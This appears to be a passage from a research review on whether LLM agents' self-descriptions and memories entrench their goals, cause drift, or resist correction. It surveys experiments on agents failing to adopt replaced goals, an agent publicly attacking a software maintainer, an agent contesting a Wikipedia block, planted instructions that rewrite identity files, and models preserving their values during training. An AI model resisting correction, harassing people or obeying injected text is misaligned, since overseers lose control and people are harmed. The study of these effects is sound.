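In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable or self-controlled persona. The models' questionnaire answers changed strongly in the expected direction, but their behavior changed little or inconsistently. For example, an agreeable persona did not reliably make them more likely to adopt a user's opinion on a moral dilemma. Without a persona, the traits that models reported also predicted their behavior poorly. Only about a quarter of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and about half of those ran in the direction expected from research on people.

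Part of the problem may be that "agreeable" does not specify what to do, since someone can be kind to a user and still disagree about a moral dilemma. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. In each game, the model could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Ten personas described different styles of learning.

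The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked more in the medical story and ran more tests in the crime story, even though this often made them less successful. Personas had large effects within one story, but most did not carry over to the others. The effects that did carry over came from personas whose wording matched an available action, such as a preference for learning through conversation. When Wang and colleagues replaced the concrete words in one such persona with abstract ones, its consistency across stories fell by 95 percent.

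If the same holds for goals, "I put small organizations first" should influence an agent more reliably than "I care about fairness", because the first statement implies a specific choice in every batch of applications. However, the personas in this study described ways of working, not goals.

Models also seem to act more consistently with their self-descriptions when reminded of them. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, measured the gap between the personality that models reported and the one their decisions suggested. They used 11 short scenarios in which people's decisions had matched their questionnaire answers. On a five-point scale, the typical gap was about 0.7 points for people and 1.2 for one of the largest models. The gap shrank in 12 of 13 models when they first had to state their traits, identify which ones the situation involved and plan how to act consistently.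 Because the models were told to be consistent, this result shows that they can bring their choices closer to a description, but not that they do so unasked.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents used the same model and differed only in their identity file, SOUL.md, which described their values, limits and tone. An agent described as speaking rarely averaged 9 words per contribution, while one described as an explainer averaged 261. An argumentative agent used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as an agent with the default file.

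Those differences are too large to dismiss easily, even with only one agent per file. But they concern style and choice of topic, and the prompt at the start of every session told the agents to follow the personality in the file. Wilson and colleagues also prevented the agents from editing their files, so the study does not show what happens when an agent does.

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Hao and Ho's question. Douglas and colleagues used system prompts to tell models they were, for example, a set of weights, a single running instance or a lineage of models. According to Hao and Ho, the researchers measured how this affected results on a test of misaligned behavior and which identities the models preferred. Douglas and colleagues argue that changing what a model identifies with can alter its behavior as much as changing its goals. If so,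 editing an agent's identity file could change what it does even if its stated goals stayed the same. This would show that the description has influence, but not that its influence grows over time.

### When the description and the default disagree

*ANIMASK* (2026) examines cases where a description conflicts with a model's default tendencies. Six models played characters in simulated stories, with and without a written persona. In about one decision in four, the persona called for something different from what the model did without it. In those cases, five of the models followed the persona 54 to 68 percent of the time, and Gemini followed it 36 percent of the time.

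These figures correspond roughly to *a* in the earlier arithmetic, the share of otherwise contrary decisions that a self-description changes to match it. The share needed to sustain a false description is always below one half, so 54 percent would be enough however strong the opposing default was. At 36 percent, the description would persist as long as the default contradicted it in no more than about 78 percent of decisions.

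The true shares for working agents are probably lower. The analysis excluded characters whose personas had not come through clearly in the model's acting, between 17 and 34 percent depending on the model. In role play, the model is also supposed to put the character first, while an agent sorting grant applications has to consider the applications themselves.

The personas kept their influence throughout long stories. Models that weren't given a persona inferred a character's personality from the scenes so far, and moved further from the written persona as the story went on. An agent that rereads a fixed description of itself may likewise stay closer to it than one that infers who it is from what it has done.

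### How a model can follow a description without knowing itself

For a language model, predicting its own behavior and following a description are different tasks. To estimate how often it gives in to users, a model would have to summarize what it does across thousands of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no such summary exists inside the model while it answers. The tendency exists only in how the weights respond to each conversation, and the model has no record of those responses. It therefore relies on what it has learned about AI assistants in general.

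A supplied self-description is already in the context window when the model makes a choice. To follow "I put small organizations first", the model has to interpret the sentence and identify the smaller applicant, but it doesn't have to predict which applicant it would otherwise have favored. A new employee can likewise follow a note on her desk before she has formed any habits. A model's answer about its own behavior is like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, because it should match what the model does. The supplied description works like the shopper's list, and the model can act on it even if it was false when someone wrote it.

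Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a similar contrast between what models prefer and what they are told in a prompt. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 percent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if the text won. Other language models compared the texts without being told which outcome each text could bring about.

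Models did not write better for an outcome they had ranked highly than for one they had ranked low. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51 percent of the comparisons, about what chance would produce. Text written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 77 percent, and text written by a model described as "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61 percent. So a small change in how the model was described affected its writing more than its stated preferences did. However, writing well is not the kind of goal that matters for the charity's agent, and a model might act on a preference in ways other than writing better.

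An agent with persistent memory could also come to describe itself more accurately, because it can read about its past behavior instead of relying on introspection. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, showing models their own measured results raised the correlation between their self-predictions and their behavior from .04 to .19. But a separate model given the same results did better, at .28, so having produced the behavior gave the models no advantage in interpreting the record.

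This lets a self-description influence the agent's choices without giving the agent any reason to defend it. If the agent follows the line about small organizations because it is in the context window, it should follow a line about one region just as readily once someone puts it there. If the agent resisted the change, the resistance would have to come from something else, such as old notes that still support the first line, default tendencies that favor it, or training of the kind Hao and Ho used.

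## Whether agents that rewrite their own records lock in or drift

An agent that follows whatever description of itself it reads will stay the same as long as the description does, but the description may change if the agent can edit it. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that records how agents edit descriptions of themselves.

### Profiles that agents can edit

In MicroVerse, 25 agents live in a simulated desert where they can move, talk, trade, attack each other and collect water. Each agent loses water at every time step and dies if it runs out. It starts with a profile of its values, moral boundaries (rules such as "I will not kill a child"), personality and goals. At every step, the agent sees two copies of this profile. The first never changes, but the agent can edit the second, its current profile, when it reflects.

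The agent also keeps notes on events and scores the importance of each from 1 to 10. When the scores of its new notes add up to a set threshold, the software prompts it to reflect. The agent then sees both profiles and its most important memories, and decides whether to revise the current profile. The instructions tell it to do so only if its experiences have genuinely changed it, and state that most reflections change nothing.

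In one study, Ng and colleagues ran the simulation for 40 time steps at each of three thresholds.

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

Altogether, only 8 of 75 profiles changed. Agents with a lower threshold made more revisions, as expected, because they had more chances to reflect. Between 8 and 15 agents died in each run, some perhaps before they could reflect.

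A second study lasted up to 300 steps and varied how quickly agents lost water. In the one set of runs that Ng and colleagues break down by group, boundaries changed in 9 of 25 agents when water loss was slowest and in 4 of 25 at each of the two faster rates. No group of agents finished with fewer boundaries than it started with, so there is no sign here that hardship weakened their stated principles.

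Agents added 111 boundaries across the nine runs of the second study. The most common theme was self-deception, with 27 additions such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the first study, the seven agents with ruthless profiles gained a total of two boundaries protecting other agents at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and none at 150, while the most helpful agents showed no net change. In the second study, the ruthless agents gained nine boundaries when water loss was slowest, but only one of the nine was a net gain in protection for others.

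These numbers are too small to establish a general direction of change. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and other models may revise their profiles more or less often. Ng and colleagues measured changes in boundaries, not goals, and did not test whether agents behaved differently after a revision.

One agent's history does look like a self-reinforcing belief. Hale, a water trader whose profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity", revised his profile five times in one run. He wrote that he had failed his boundaries through "reorganization" instead of by clear choice, and later described himself as "capable of self-deception". The agent read each revision at every later step, so one unflattering description may have encouraged the next, but the descriptions may also have been accurate. This happened in only one of Hale's nine runs, and in six of the others he died before he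 could reflect.

### Three outcomes that look alike

At least three things could keep an agent's behavior the same for a long time. The agent may still be following its assigned goal. It may be following a goal from its own notes, which could match the assigned goal or have replaced it. Or it may have returned to default tendencies that happen to produce the same behavior.

Suppose the charity's agent still favors small organizations after twenty weeks. To find out why, the director could replace the line "I put small organizations first" with an instruction to favor one region, once with the agent's notes in place and then again without them.

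| What the director changes | If the assigned line decides | If the agent's notes decide | If default tendencies decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the line, keeps the notes | Favors the region | Still favors small organizations | Still favors small organizations |
| Replaces the line, deletes the notes | Favors the region | Favors the region | Still favors small organizations |

A real agent is likely to be a mixture of these three. The table shows that all three behave identically until the director changes something, so watching an agent is not enough to tell them apart.

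MicroVerse does not distinguish between the outcomes either. Most agents kept the profile they were given, but they saw the original profile at every step and read that change was unusual. When ruthless agents added rules to protect others, they may have been returning to the helpful behavior that Claude Haiku 4.5 learned in training, or they may have been responding to what had happened to them in the desert. Ng and colleagues say they would need to run agents without an assigned persona to separate these explanations.

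### Copying earlier work

Many agents look up records of similar past tasks and use them as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when those examples are the agent's own work. One of their three agents wrote code to answer questions about medical records, another predicted the path a car should take, and the third identified attacks on computer networks. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o mini, and each completed between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

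Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. It then added nothing, all of its own work, only the work that a language model approved, or only the work that was close enough to the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent added to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
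| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work checked against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Xiong and colleagues also found what they call experience-following, in which the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This similarity alone does not show that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

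A further test with the driving agent is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues let it retrieve the same examples as before but replaced its recorded paths with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions grew over time, which suggests that errors in its memory were leading to new errors that it then stored.

An agent that stores a failed attempt as an example to follow makes an error similar to misreading a contradiction as support. Checking attempts before storing them can keep the error from reinforcing itself, but only if the check is good. Having a language model approve attempts nearly doubled the medical agent's success rate, but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing.

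These tasks had correct answers and did not require agents to choose between goals. But an agent that copies its past decisions could keep pursuing a goal after someone has removed that goal from its self-description, even without any belief about what kind of agent it is. For example, the charity's agent might receive an application from a small clinic, look up three similar clinics it recommended last month, and recommend this one too.

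Agents can also store general lessons drawn from their records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) raises the concern that a bad lesson may come back. An agent that follows a mistaken rule leaves a record of mistaken actions, and when it later looks for lessons in that record, it may infer the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

To test whether storing lessons helps, Wang and colleagues gave agents ten rounds of 50 training tasks, such as household chores in a text-based game or finding products in a simulated online shop. The agents wrote guidance for a task and then either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four comparisons. On household chores, the difference was 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next (96.0 percent success against 92.7) and 28 points for Llama-4-Scout (54.7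 against 26.7).

This shows that keeping self-written rules can do harm, but not that bad rules produce more bad rules. To test that, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule to the records it was based on, then identified which stored rules the agent had been reading when it created those records. In most of the six settings they examined, a new rule was more likely to be bad if at least one of these earlier rules was bad, with a difference of up to 55 percentage points. However, they labeled a rule bad if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it, so a harmless rule could be labeled bad if agents retrieved it mainly for difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the association as consistent with their theory, not as proof of it.

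Another test measured the immediate effect of rules on 30 other tasks. Correct rules raised the agent's success rate from 23 to 40 percent, while deliberately incorrect ones lowered it to 20 percent. In this test, at least, incorrect rules did little harm.

### Reading one's own mistakes

Mistakes can add up over a long task even when none of them causes another. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each step right has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that reading past mistakes also makes a model more likely to make new ones.

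In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of each model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier mistakes rose.

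Larger models handled long conversations better, but even very large ones did worse when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training teaches models to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. This differs from both explanations of self-verification in people, which rely on a wish for a coherent self or a belief about which sources to trust.

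The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason step by step before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read this reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Agents with persistent memory may not be able to ignore their earlier answers in this way. The charity's agent has to consult its notes to know which applications it rejected last week, so reasoning may protect it less than it protects a model that can start each sum afresh.

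Models can sometimes reread their own output without getting worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter that went up by one at each step, although they had failed to maintain a running total. The total gave them more chances to make a first mistake, because every turn required looking up a number and adding numbers of up to two digits.

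### Persistence as a design goal

Some developers want agents to develop lasting dispositions. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, Liu (2026) argues that current agents can record a lesson without changing how they tend to behave, and proposes letting an agent's reflections alter its tendencies directly.

Liu tested the idea in a simulation without a language model. Each agent moves between four states, which are calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. It has a preference *V* for each state, and all preferences start at zero. After each step, the agent receives feedback *r* on how well its behavior in the current state suited its own experience. It then updates its preference for that state:

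new *V* = *V* + 0.05 × tanh(2*r*).

The function tanh keeps each change between −0.05 and 0.05, and the simulation also limits how far a preference can move from zero. The simulation multiplies each state's original chance of being entered next by *e* to the power 4*V*, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A preference of 0.5 therefore multiplies a state's chance by about 7.4 before rescaling. The agent then enters that state more often, and continued good feedback strengthens the preference further.

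In each of 30 simulations, five identical agents ran for 600 steps. Liu measured how predictable their next state was, on a scale from 0 (all four states equally likely) to 1 (one state certain). Average predictability rose from 0.25 to 0.84, and the agents in a group usually settled into different dominant states. Other agents that received the same feedback but did not update their preferences stayed at 0.25.

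Liu then tried to dislodge the dispositions. After 300 steps, each agent received negative feedback whenever it was in its dominant state. All 150 agents left that state and settled into a new one, half of them within 152 steps. The share of time they spent in the old state fell from 94 to 6 percent.

The loop that built each disposition also helped to undo it, because an agent that was usually in one state often received the penalty. Unlike the person in Rabin and Schrag's model, the agent never misread a penalty as a reward. The limit on preferences also kept old successes from accumulating indefinitely. But Liu introduced the penalty only at step 300, so the experiment does not show whether older dispositions are harder to change. The experiment also concerned ways of behaving, not goals. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, was used only afterwards, to speak for the agents in interviews and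 a group discussion.

### When an agent has to change goals

The most direct evidence on goals comes from simulated stock trading. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that manages a portfolio with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. No stock serves both goals. The drift score measures how far the share of its budget that the agent puts into stocks serving its assigned goal falls below the share it puts there when nothing pushes it toward the other goal. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

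In the first test, agents received 30 rounds of news stories and emails that favored the other goal but never told them to adopt it. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models had scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if assigned to pursue profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if assigned to cut emissions. A prompt telling them to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift. The models may have leaned toward lower emissions by default, in which case some of this drift was a return to that default. Arike and colleagues caution that the messages in the two versions may also have differed in persuasiveness.

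In the second test, the agent had to switch goals. Its long-term goal was to cut emissions, but its instructions were to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. All four models drifted more the longer they had pursued profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. It still bought low-emission stocks after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though in the hardest version it was slightly slow to sell the others.

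Arike and colleagues call this goal drift because the agent departs from its assigned long-term goal. But it could equally be entrenchment, since the temporary goal became harder to leave the longer the agent had pursued it. A default preference for low emissions would not explain this difficulty, because it would have made the change easier. This is one of the few experiments that compare the same change early and late, as a test of entrenchment should. However, the agents received no new instruction when it was time to switch, so they may have failed to notice that the fund had grown large enough, or not realized what to sell.

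Most models were also better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones. The charity's agent would be doing the same if it approved new grants in the chosen region but kept renewing grants to small organizations elsewhere. Someone who looked only at the new grants would think it had changed its goal completely.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single repeated token, keeping the text the same length. Agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. They then replaced the agent's past actions with random text. Agents drifted more as the number of random examples grew, apparently because they were continuing the pattern instead of following their instructions. The models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most before, but most of these correlations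 were not statistically significant.

### Newer models and inherited records

Later models resisted pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-round pressure test with a more explicit prompt. Models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no drift, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

The newer models did less well when they took over from an agent that had already drifted, which shows that a record can influence a model that had no part in creating it. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually recognized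 the right goal but struggled to act on it fully.

The wording of the instructions was part of the problem. When the prompt did not specify that the whole budget, including stocks already held, should serve the goal, GPT-5-mini also failed to return fully to that goal. This failure looks more like uncertainty about what to do with old investments than attachment to an old goal.

Menon and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the director's correction. A model pursued profits for 15 rounds. They then changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and let the same model continue for 10 rounds with its history intact. The results differed sharply between models:

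| Model | Response to the new goal |
|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models | Reliably switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard version | Consistently failed to switch |
| Qwen3-235B | Consistently failed to switch |

In the models that failed, 15 rounds of past behavior outweighed the current instruction. The table for the charity's agent predicts this result if the notes determine the agent's behavior, although the record here consisted of past trades and messages, not a goal the agent had written for itself. The models may not have been defending the old goal. Menon and colleagues replaced the instruction without announcing the change, so a model may not have detected it or may have treated the new text as an error. The emails and news stories in the second phase also pushed toward profits. Because the first phase always lasted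 15 rounds, the test does not show whether a goal becomes harder to replace over time.

Obedience in simpler situations did not predict which models would switch goals. When the system prompt gave one goal and a user message immediately gave another, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet it reliably adopted the new goal in the reversal test. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini but failed the reversal test. A developer who checks only whether a fresh agent obeys its system prompt may learn little about whether it will accept a later change.

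These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Menon and colleagues also found that inherited records had different effects in a simulated emergency room, so the trading results may not apply to other tasks.

### Text that passes through a model many times

The trading agents kept a growing record. When an agent repeatedly rewrites a summary and discards the previous version, the process is more like the game of telephone, in which each person passes on a message as they understood it.

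*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies this idea to language models. One model rephrases a human-written text without trying to change its meaning, the next model rephrases the result, and so on. The paper looks for attractors, forms that texts tend to move toward and then keep. If an attractor exists, texts that start very different should become alike in some respect.

Comparing several copies of an agent can help show whether its self-description is returning to the model's default tendencies or changing through random errors, which watching a single copy would not reveal. Suppose ten copies of the charity's agent start with ten different goals and repeatedly rewrite their self-descriptions. If they all end up saying they support "high-impact organizations", the model's defaults are probably responsible. If they change in ten different directions, random errors are a better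 explanation.

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a chain of 50 model-based agents, none with an assigned personality, that passed on a story. The story stayed the same through several agents, then changed, then stayed the same again for a while. These preliminary results come from a single chain, but they show how easily someone could mistake a stretch without changes for stability. Even if each rewriting has a constant 5 percent chance of changing a goal, a change takes 20 rewritings on average.

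Working agents go through a similar process. In the Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the software summarized the older parts of long sessions. The researchers logged each summary because the summary alone might change an agent's behavior. The agents' identity files stayed fixed, however, so each agent could reread its original description even if its summary had changed.

### Agents in public

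Outside experiments, many agents can edit the files that describe them. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, explains how this works in OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents on Moltbook. OpenClaw loads an identity file, SOUL.md, and a compressed history, MEMORY.md, which the agent often writes itself. An agent with permission to change SOUL.md can rewrite its own character, and other people can trick it into doing so by planting instructions in something it reads.

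Wilson and colleagues cite Li's earlier research on Moltbook, which found that agents' behavior depended mostly on SOUL.md and very little on how other agents responded. The agents were hard to influence through conversation but changed readily when someone edited the file. Their behavior persisted without resisting correction, which suggests that the assigned description determined it.

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Wilson and colleagues cite Shambaugh for documented cases of personality drift and hostile behavior in agents that can edit their own SOUL.md, which is why they kept their own agents from doing so. But they mention these cases only briefly and don't specify which lines an agent wrote and which came from its operator. If the operator wrote the hostile lines, the agent was following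 its assigned description. If the agent added them over time, it had drifted, and if it then kept them because its notes supported them, the new character may have become entrenched.

Lewis also describes Tom, an agent that Wikipedia blocked from editing after its editors asked whether a person was behind the account. Tom conceded that it was a bot but objected to the policy in a blog post, saying of its articles, "I wrote those articles" and "I chose them." This resembles how people respond when someone challenges their view of themselves, but a language model that reads about such a dispute can defend the agent without having become more committed to that position. To show that Tom's memory had entrenched its view of itself, someone would need earlier versions of its files and its response to the same challenge before it had written so much about being an author.

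## What it takes to correct an agent whose memory supports its self-description

The easiest way to correct an agent is to edit the file that describes it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether this is enough once the agent has built up memories under a different description.

### Restoring the description but not the memory

Tallam's agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description was of a careful, thorough agent that asks clarifying questions and admits what it does not know. Tallam replaced it with one of a concise, decisive agent that keeps caveats to a minimum. The agent then received five messages from a user whose team wanted fast answers, and decided what to store in its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and left the memory in place.

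Tallam compared the restored agent with three others. All four advised on five awkward decisions, such as whether to release a security patch before all the data had come in. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7.

| Agent | Decisiveness | Thoroughness | Openness about uncertainty | Fit with edited description | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
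| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, with memory | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Editing the description raised the fit with the edited character from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original, 3.4 of those 5 points remained, or 68 percent. The share remaining was 65 percent for decisiveness and 94 percent for both thoroughness and openness about uncertainty. The agent had its original description available when it gave these answers but mostly did not act on it, as one would expect if its notes determined its behavior.

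The experiment is very small. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each of the five tasks were answered once. The judge also saw the agent's current self-description with each answer, and a hasty answer may have seemed hastier next to a description of a careful agent. Both edited agents already had the highest possible score for fit, so the scale cannot show whether memory strengthened the new character.

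A more serious problem is that the agent may have been doing what its user wanted. One of the five messages asked it to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response." An assistant that stores this request and later gives quick answers is following a preference that nobody has withdrawn. Tallam did not test an agent that kept the careful description throughout. Such an agent might have stored the same messages and become just as hasty, in which case the edited description would not have caused the haste.

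The edit also changed how the agent gave advice but not what it was trying to achieve. Since every agent with a memory received the same five messages, the experiment does not show whether a longer history would have made the correction harder.

Tallam ran a second experiment with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no judge, and measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer to the same task. After Tallam restored the description, the answers were still, on average, about 80 percent as far away as they had been with the edited description and the memory together. But this time the memory consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance, that had nothing to do with either description. They may have changed the answers just because the models imitated the short replies. With the original description, GPT-4o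 mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters without the memory and 575 with it.

Tallam did not combine restoring the description with clearing the memory in either experiment. Tallam acknowledges that the second experiment therefore cannot show that memory was the cause, and has planned a larger one that includes this condition.

### Keeping an answer and giving it up

Nobody told Tallam's agent that it was wrong. Other researchers have tested what models do when someone contradicts them, mostly on questions of fact.

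Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice that supposedly came from a second model with a stated accuracy, and made a final choice. The researchers varied whether the model could see its own first answer when making that final choice. This comparison is impossible with people, because they remember what they have just said.

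Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 13 percent of the time when it could see that answer and 33 percent when the answer was hidden. When the advice contradicted its answer, the figures were 39 and 85 percent. Seeing its answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it was making the same mistake as the woman who becomes surer each time her husband repeats an opinion she already knew.

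The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. This looks more like self-verification than most of the evidence on language models does, because it mattered whose answer it was. The credibility account does not obviously predict this result, since agreement from another model would be new evidence, unlike the model's own earlier answer. But the account could still explain it if the model treated its own answers as more reliable than those of others.

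The same model also overreacted to contradiction. Suppose its confidence in an answer is 80 percent and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 63 percent, so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would leave its confidence at 36 percent, and it would switch answers. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight.

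A correction usually contains both an objection and a replacement. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. When the user objected without offering another answer, the model abandoned 71 of its correct answers and fixed only 12 of its 81 mistakes. When the user mentioned the correct answer without objecting, it fixed 57 mistakes. But it also abandoned 77 correct answers when the user mentioned a plausible wrong one in the same way, so it mostly adopted whatever answer the user supplied.

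All 81 mistakes survived both when the user asked again and when the user started a new conversation, so they came from the model's training rather than from what it had written earlier. Supplying the right answer at that point fixed between 75 and 95 percent of them, depending on the wording. Likewise, clearing an agent's memory will not change behavior that comes from its default tendencies.

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it gives in to users too easily. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models reversed about 46 percent of their answers when asked "are you sure?" In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4 to 11 percent of answers, but models gave up a correct answer in 13 to 27.5 percent of cases when users insisted on something false. The two experiments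 used different tasks, so these figures do not show how much models have improved.

An agent that gives in easily can be hard to correct, because it may accept the director's new policy on Monday and drop it on Tuesday when an applicant objects. The paradoxical method Swann used relies on people protesting against an exaggerated version of their views, so it could backfire with a model that adopts the exaggeration. A model that yields on facts may still resist changes to its goals, since some models have acted to preserve their values during training.

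### Correcting the memory too

The obvious response to Tallam's result is to correct the memory along with the description, but it is hard to find everything the agent has made from the old notes. The charity's agent may have used them to write a summary, a scoring template and a list of recommended applicants. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly warns that after a preference is corrected, the earlier version can still affect a workflow that copied it.

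*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting or correcting an item, or by changing a tool that the agent used. Between 70 and 94 percent of the affected items were still available to the agent afterwards. The paper's own method first withdraws everything that depends on the faulty item. It then rebuilds what it can from sound material and restores a rebuilt item only if it passes a set of checks.

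The repair left no faulty items in use, but only if the system had a complete record of what each item came from. When 1 percent of the links between items and their sources were missing, 18 percent of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything further along the chain. When 5 percent were missing, 62 percent stayed in use. The agent also lost much of what it had learned. After a correction, Zhao and colleagues could return only 45 percent of the potentially repairable items to use on one benchmark and 33 percent on another.

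They also tested a skill a model had learned through fine-tuning. Repairing the stored text hardly affected what the model had learned in its weights, while retraining the weights alone left 83 percent of actions relying on outdated text. An agent with a self-conception in its weights, like the models Hao and Ho fine-tuned, would probably need both kinds of repair.

Deleting suspect notes is simpler, but the agent may need the information in them. *StateWise* (2026) reports that corrupting a single memory record cut one measure of success from 81 to 39 percent. Removing the record reduced the harm but left the agent without details it needed to finish the task. In Tallam's experiment, deleting the memory would have made the agent forget what its user had asked for.

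More selective repairs also have drawbacks. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced which steps had depended on a bad memory and repeated only those that affected the final answer. This produced a correct answer in 85 percent of 150 test cases, compared with 77 percent for the best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair. But when the agent used its repaired memory again, the failure recurred 27 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the alternative. A director who checks only the next decision after a correction could easily miss the recurrence.

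Another option is to leave the old notes alone and add a record of the correction. *AMBER* (2026) describes cases in which two web agents tried a command that their software did not allow. The agent that only added to its memory kept a note of the error and did not repeat it. The other agent rewrote its memory, lost the note, and in one task issued the same command eight times. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a correction should be stored where the agent cannot lose it when summarizing. The old notes would still be there, though, and a single added note might not outweigh them. In the trading experiments, 15 rounds of past behavior outweighed a new instruction in some models.

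Many deployed agents may have none of these options. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the systems it covers.

### Records from outside and fixed profiles

An agent's notes are less likely to protect its self-description if someone else writes them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent kept its own store of records and nobody tried to deceive it. The store still became 99 percent false, and every false record after the first step came from the agent itself.

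The charity could have its payment software log the size and region of every organization that receives a grant. This would prevent a grant to a large organization from being recorded as support for small ones. But if the agent is choosing small organizations because of the line "I put small organizations first", an accurate log will still support that line.

The agent might also give an outside record less weight than its own notes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models as judges, and all of them rated text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. The models were rating quality, though, and an agent deciding which record to believe may behave differently.

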